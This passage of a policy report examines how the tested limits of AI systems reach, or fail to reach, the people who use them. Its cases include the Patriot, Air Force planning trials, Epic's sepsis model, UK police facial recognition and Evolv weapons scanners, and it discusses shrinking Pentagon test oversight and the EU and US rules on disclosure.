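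The battery also had limited communications because some of its equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and it did not have a complete picture of the aircraft in the area. An evaluator who tested the Patriot as part of a complete network would have tested a different system from the one that fired. In the vehicle detector's record, this reliance on a network would belong under assumptions about users and procedures, with an instruction for what to do when the network is missing.

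The two men in the Tornado did not operate the Patriot, but they needed to know its limits as much as its crew did, because a pilot can sometimes choose another route or check that the aircraft's identification equipment is working. British policy now requires the Ministry of Defence to communicate an AI system's operating context to "relevant stakeholders", which could reasonably include friendly pilots. But the policy binds only the ministry, and the Patriot battery belonged to an ally. Two countries that share an airspace would have to agree separately on which limits to tell each other.

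### Plans that ignored the weather

In 2025 the Air Force tried out AI tools that plan air operations. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer involved in the work, described one trial to reporters that September. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. They could, for instance, call for a type of sensor unsuited to the weather.

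An error like this is easy to miss. A planner would notice an aircraft with no fuel, but a plan that sends an infrared camera above thick cloud can look sensible on a screen. A tired planner with ten plans to review and little time may check the routes and forget the cloud. The need for speed makes this worse, because checking every plan in detail would use up the time the software saves.

A short warning would help, such as "The software may choose sensors that can't see through the forecast weather. Check each sensor against the forecast before you compare plans." The developers could also add an automatic check, since the forecast and the sensor's limits are available as data. That would be more reliable than a warning and is probably the better fix.

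The trial served its purpose by exposing the limit before anyone depended on the software in combat, and an official described the limit in public. The official's remarks don't establish whether anyone then recorded the limit in a document for planners. They also don't show how today's models would perform, because the tools have changed a great deal since the summer of 2025.

### Fewer people to read the records

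The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the outside reader for many of these records. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He called some of the office's functions "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and blamed them for slowing weapons deliveries to troops, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

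Accounts of the size of the cut differ because some count authorised posts and others count staff. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), so it lost 96 of them, or about three-quarters. But some of those posts were vacant. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the memo. By that measure, the total fell from 94 people to 46, or by about half.

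The memo also ended contractors' support within seven days, with a chance to ask for exceptions. The predicted savings were $300 million a year. Ninety-six salaries would total far less than that, so most of the savings presumably came from the contractors and their work.

In 2025 the office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list. With 82 civilian staff, that was about two programmes each, and with 30 it is almost six. The load is heavier in practice because some of the staff are administrators. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, sometimes in areas of warfare they didn't know well. Someone who doesn't know how a radar behaves in rain, for example, is less likely to notice that a test plan leaves rain out.

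GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That warning bears directly on handover records. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the Pentagon's operational test office during President Trump's first term, said about 30 people could not do all the work the law requires of the office.

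Many newer programmes are not on the oversight list. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for prototypes and equipment that is nearly ready. In February 2026 the Director's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on that route. Staff in the Director's office warned that the services could use fast routes to avoid legally required operational and live fire tests.

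The other 95 or so programmes may still be tested, because each service has its own test organisation. But their test documents have no reader outside the service that wants the weapon. Under the AI manual, the test strategy, with its model and data cards, goes to the Director only for programmes under oversight. So a vague card is more likely to be accepted on a fast programme, where the troops will also receive the equipment soonest.

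Even on the slower routes, operators have had little formal part in tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which ask users for feedback throughout development. The policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most weapons spending, largely didn't require this. The policies for software and urgent needs did somewhat better. GAO found the same omission in documents from eight programmes. Without regular contact, evaluators have fewer chances to hear which conditions crews expect to meet.

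### Waivers and new duties

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry report that the board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. The requirement for model and data cards comes from the department's own manual, so the board could presumably waive it. The law requires the Director to approve operational test plans for major weapon programmes, so the board could not waive that requirement. But many AI tools are too small to count as major programmes, and their tests have less legal protection.

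The board's power to waive tests isn't evidence that it has misused that power. Some requirements should be dropped, such as a repeated test whose result nobody will read. But the handover record should show each waiver. If the board lets the vehicle detector skip its tests in haze, the crews' page should say "not tested" for haze and give the date of the waiver, so that saving time doesn't make the detector look better than the evidence allows.

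In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also tells the department to create a team to assess AI models and write a common framework for the assessments. The framework could make it much easier to compare results from different services, but someone will still have to send those results to the people who use the models.

### Does delay cost more lives than missing records?

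Hegseth's argument that slowness is more dangerous than imperfect AI has some basis in the department's record. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. A unit waiting for a vehicle detector has to search by eye, and it will miss vehicles that even a mediocre detector would have found. Soldiers can die because a test took too long, but nobody will hold an inquiry into those deaths.

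The Patriot's history supports this up to a point, since the corrected software reached Dhahran one day too late in 1991.

Critics reply that tests get the blame for delays that began elsewhere. According to GAO, programmes start with unrealistic plans, and tests often reveal problems that were already there. If so, skipping a test leaves the problem for the crew to discover. Kane and Chaudhry warn that the crew may then stop using the system.

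GAO's recommendations suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. GAO wants testers to join a programme early, test small versions repeatedly and hear from users throughout, as leading companies do to deliver products quickly. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The case for speed is strongest against long test programmes that measure things no crew will need, and much weaker against writing down what the tests have already found. FEMA would have lost no time by noting that its model confused types of dwelling. A commander who thinks a system with 40% recall in snow is worth fielding can field it tomorrow with that figure on an accompanying page.

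### Neglect and secrecy

An outsider can call a case neglect only with evidence that someone knew about a limit, or had a duty to look for it, and didn't pass it on. The public cases vary a good deal in how well they meet this standard.

| Case | Did someone know of the limit? | Did the people who needed it get it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FEMA's damage model | Yes, its officials did | GAO found no written record for later users |
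| Patriot identification, 2003 | Yes, from training exercises | Crews' instructions are not public, but nobody had fixed the fault |
| Maven in snow | Yes, by 2024 | Not public |
| Air Force planning trials | Yes, by September 2025 | Not public |
| Ten projects in the 2025 survey | Six offices had identified risks | The reported answers don't cover this |

Only the first two rows show neglect. In the others, good records may exist on classified networks, but outsiders have few ways to find out. Most federal agencies have to publish a list of their uses of AI, but the Department of Defense doesn't have to. GAO's auditors had to use a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose their four defence purchases.

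Outsiders are also losing one of their best sources. The Director's annual report for 2024 ran to 498 pages, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) followed in March. But in August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons tests. Troops may lose little directly, since they were never the main readers, but journalists and researchers will find it harder to notice a weapon's limits when nobody is discussing them.

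Keeping a particular limit secret is often justified because an enemy could exploit it, but it is harder to defend secrecy about whether a record exists. Auditors with security clearance could visit a sample of units that use AI, ask an operator at each to produce the current list of known limits, and count how many can. They could publish that count without revealing any of the limits.

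## How health care, policing and security screening have used and neglected these records

Outsiders can check civil AI more easily than military AI, because hospitals, police forces and schools have to deal with regulators, courts and journalists. Civil cases show in more detail how test results reach the people who rely on them without the conditions of the test.

### The European rule on instructions

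Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest, among civil rules, to requiring a handover record. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the accuracy that the supplier tested for and that users can expect, along with any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may change it. The instructions must also cover foreseeable misuse, maintenance and the system's expected lifetime.

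If the invented vehicle detector were a high-risk civil product, its supplier would have to mention snow and haze. Rain is also a foreseeable problem for any camera, but the supplier might not have to mention it, because Article 13 doesn't expressly require suppliers to list conditions they never tested. It requires results for particular groups of people, and information about the test data, only "when appropriate". It doesn't mention thresholds or the number of test cases, so a supplier might report 90% accuracy, add a sentence about bad weather and argue that it had complied.

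The instructions go to the "deployer", usually an organisation such as a hospital or a police force. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system, but a nurse who sees the alerts may never see the instructions.

Article 13 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing it came into force six days earlier. The law firm Cooley identifies this law as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the rule now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include facial recognition by police, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I.

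The EU AI Act will not help a weapon crew, because Article 2 excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the AI's purpose rather than its technology, so the Act could apply to a police force using a detector borrowed from an army.

### A sepsis model at a Michigan hospital

Epic, an American company whose software holds patient records for many hospitals, supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis. Epic reported in its own documents that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

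Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. They also tested the alert at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
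| --- | --- | --- |
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition. Even the 33% overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of these patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

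Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That may well be true. If so, the stated performance depends on that tuning, and a hospital needs to see this condition beside the figure.

The other missing condition was the definition of what the model predicted. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was changing its definition of sepsis onset to rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that learns to spot patients whom doctors have just begun to treat can look very accurate but flag them too late to help. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the model did much worse when they counted only the scores it gave before treatment began.

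Epic knew how it had defined sepsis and which patients it had used. A hospital with only the AUC would have had to run its own study to discover how much these mattered. The cost to patients is unknown, since nobody can tell from such a study how many would have lived with a better warning. STAT reported that Epic also began to advise hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. (The Michigan results come from one hospital and an old version, so they don't describe the model that Epic supplies now.)

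### American labels for medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that labels describe the model's inputs, development and test data, performance and known limitations, and it included an example model card. FDA guidance is advice, whether draft or final, so a manufacturer can satisfy the law another way.

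Public documents about FDA-reviewed AI medical devices contain little information about how the models were tested. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information about the model and its tests. The average score was 3.3, and over half of the summaries gave no performance figure. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA published principles for good practice in 2021. A hospital may receive more information in a device's manual, but it can't easily use manuals to compare products because it doesn't have them when it is still choosing.

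Many tools that advise doctors do not meet the FDA's definition of a medical device. The most useful rule for these tools came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the requirements for federal certification of patient-record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule, finalised in late 2023, as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

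Since January 2025, developers of certified health software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists intended use, out-of-scope use, and descriptions of the training and test data among them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, also lists known risks, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. Users must be able to open this information from the software, and its contents are close to those of a handover record.

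ONC is about to abolish the model card requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven others, changes that included removing the model card requirement completely. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removes the model card requirement. Developers have to disclose the attributes until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the procedure behind the rule.

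According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they manage risks and monitor a model whose performance may drift. The $1.55 billion saving counts about $108 million a year indefinitely and covers the whole rule, so it doesn't measure what the model cards cost.

ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Reed Smith, a law firm, noted that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit.

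The claim about clinicians is plausible, since people in the traffic-light experiment who had only a card did no better with the AI than the AI did alone. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software. Whoever writes a short page for the ward also needs the details of the test. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. The comparison fits, since people with a nut allergy need the label even though most shoppers ignore it.

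From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information about a tool the FDA does not review will generally have to require it in the contract. A defence buyer is in the same position, but the hospital has less bargaining power if all its patient records are already in the supplier's software.

### British police and the undisclosed threshold

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare a picture from an investigation, such as a frame from a security camera, with photographs the police already hold. The main national retrospective system belongs to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office, the interior ministry, provides the system, and the German company Cognitec made the algorithm. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that forces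 and other agencies run around 25,000 searches a month.

The Home Office paid the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm. The laboratory tested version 5.5, the version the police were using (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). When the right person was among the stored photographs, the algorithm found them in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting.

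The problem was false positives, which here are searches that return somebody even though the person in the picture isn't among the photographs. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the false positive rates at what it calls a lower setting, and the last column converts them to counts.

| Person in the picture | False positive rate | False results in 10,000 such searches |
| --- | --- | --- |
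| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men only | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women only | 9.9% | 990 |

An officer who knew only the 99% figure would have had no reason to treat a result for a Black woman with more caution than one for a white man. The Home Office summary described this finding as a greater likelihood of incorrectly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", without giving the rates or the threshold.

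Biometric Update reported that the laboratory found significant differences by sex, age and skin colour at a threshold of 0.8. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council both refused to say which threshold was in use, so it is hard to establish whether forces were using exactly that setting.

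According to their article, which is based on the council's own documents, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

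At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The documents, as Wilding and Boffey describe them, count possible matches whether or not they were correct. The forces understandably saw the 10,500 difference as lost leads, but the higher threshold saved detectives a lot of work if most of those leads pointed to the wrong people, and let offenders go unidentified if most pointed to the right ones. To make a sound decision about the threshold, the council needed to know the share of true matches found at each setting.

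A low threshold may be justified when police are looking for a murder suspect, even if it returns many wrong faces, provided that a person checks each one. The Home Office relies on this argument. It says that a trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the match, and officers must find other evidence before they act. A handover record would list these steps as assumptions about users and procedures, and somebody would need to check whether they were followed.

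Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of a November report by the police inspectorate. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a facial recognition match was intelligence and not evidence. Some checked too little before they acted, and in a small number of cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users had also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces, which nobody should expect to succeed 99% of the time. The Home Office had said a year earlier that the police had reissued their training and guidance, so either some investigators missed them or they didn't work.

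The full harm from these searches is unknown. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from them by November 2025, according to the council's documents, but there is no count of people police questioned by mistake.

The laboratory's findings were also slow to reach the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said that it had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The police chiefs had known for more than a year by then. Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office's own tests had already found more false positives among women, and differences between racial groups, in 2022.

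The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. It said that the new algorithm can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to test it in early 2026. The inspectors still found bias in the algorithm they examined. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias, and that the current version was 5.9. The police may have been using software with a fault that the supplier had already reduced, but they would have needed a new test to know.

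On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog. The legislation could easily require police to publish the threshold beside the error rates.

The record should also state the size of the database, because each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. If a laboratory measured a false positive rate of 0.04% with 100,000 photographs, and each comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, the rate with 19 million would be about 7%. The actual rate could differ, because comparisons between real faces are not independent and some algorithms adjust for the size of the database.

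### Live cameras

The police handled the test of their live cameras better. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police in London and South Wales Police were using. Computer Weekly reported that the forces could get "equitable" results if they set the threshold to 0.6. Officers can use this instruction because it gives a number they can read off the screen, and anyone outside the police can ask whether a force is following it.

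The evidence for calling the 0.64 threshold "equitable" is limited. According to Biometric Update, the laboratory found no false positives at 0.64 or above with a watchlist of 178,000 images, and eight at thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62, with no statistically significant difference between groups. If false positives were equally likely in two groups of the same size, chance alone would split eight of them 7–1 or more unevenly about 7% of the time, so even a 7–1 split would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.64 threshold is safer mainly because it produced fewer false positives overall.

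Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a parliamentary committee that these tests were a snapshot of one version of one system. This limits what the tests can prove and is a reason to print the version number next to the threshold.

### Weapons scanners in schools and hospitals

Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. It advertised them as an AI system that finds weapons and ignores harmless items like keys and phones, so people wouldn't have to stop and empty their pockets. A buyer can't judge that claim without knowing which weapons and harmless items the testers used.

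A centre for sports security at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner in 2021, and a public report gave it high marks. In 2022, BBC News and IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, reported that a fuller, private version showed the scanner had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 61%). The test was small, but even a 24% miss rate would matter to a head teacher who worries more about knives than guns.

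Evolv argued that publishing detailed results would help attackers. This concern is reasonable, since someone planning an attack could benefit from knowing that a knife has a fair chance of getting through. But a company can give a school the results in confidence. The school can then decide whether to search bags by hand as well, which it won't do if it believes the scanner finds every weapon.

In October 2022 a student at a school with the scanners stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that the scanner had missed. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *FTC Takes Action Against Evolv Technologies* (2024), school officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all pupils set off a false alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to stop 500 pupils every morning. The test conditions missing in this case were the type of object and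 the sensitivity setting, although the testers and the company knew about the problem with knives.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive marketing, alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless items. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The settlement order forbids the company from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarms or test results. It also required Evolv to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but didn't require the same for hospitals that had bought the product.

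Evolv paid no fine. The order forbids it to lie about how the scanner handles knives but doesn't require it to give buyers its test results, so a buyer who wants the figure for knives still has to ask. Evolv also wrongly said at one point that a British government security agency had tested the scanner. A private company had done the test using the agency's specifications, and Evolv corrected the claim after the BBC questioned it in 2024.

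### What civil users have that soldiers don't

Michigan's researchers could test the sepsis model because their hospital held both the scores and the patients' outcomes, and no secrecy law stopped them from publishing. Other hospitals then learned of the problem from a medical journal. A drone crew that counted its detector's misses over snow could tell its own commanders, but the next country or company to buy the detector would probably never find out.

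Liability also differs between policing and the military. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner, brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police after London's live cameras wrongly identified him and officers detained him for about 30 minutes. American soldiers generally can't sue their government for injuries that arise from their service, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Feres v. United States* (1950). *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) also protects suppliers that built equipment to reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of any dangers that they knew of and it didn't. This gives suppliers a good reason to tell the buyer about known limits, but no reason to tell the crew. The Pentagon's rules on test reports have the same gap.

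A supplier that knowingly gives the government false test results risks heavy damages under the False Claims Act. But the law mostly doesn't punish a supplier for reporting an accurate average that hides a bad result in snow.

Defence ought to do better in one respect, because the Pentagon is often the only American buyer of a weapon system and can refuse to pay until it has the training data and has run its own tests. No single hospital could demand that of Epic, and hospitals had no independent agency to test the sepsis model for them. The model was available to hundreds of hospitals before Wong and colleagues published their results.

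Civil agencies can be secretive too. The Police National Database is a civil system, but it has been run much like a defence programme. A single ministry provides it, police forces have no rival product to switch to, and officials withheld both the threshold and the test results for over a year. The records of WISeR, an American trial in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for treatment, became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. The government had already sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers without telling the public. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The AI was not necessarily wrong about the other 22%, because it may have referred doubtful requests to a person.

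Regulators got involved late in all these cases. The Federal Trade Commission acted two years after the stabbing, and the British data regulator heard about the bias from the police system's owners after 14 months. Even so, they could embarrass the organisation in public, which an army's own chain of command has little incentive to do.

The British inspection may be the easiest part for defence to copy. Inspectors visited the people who used the matches and checked whether they knew what a match meant. Auditors who visit military units to ask for the list of known limits could also ask the operators what the entries mean.
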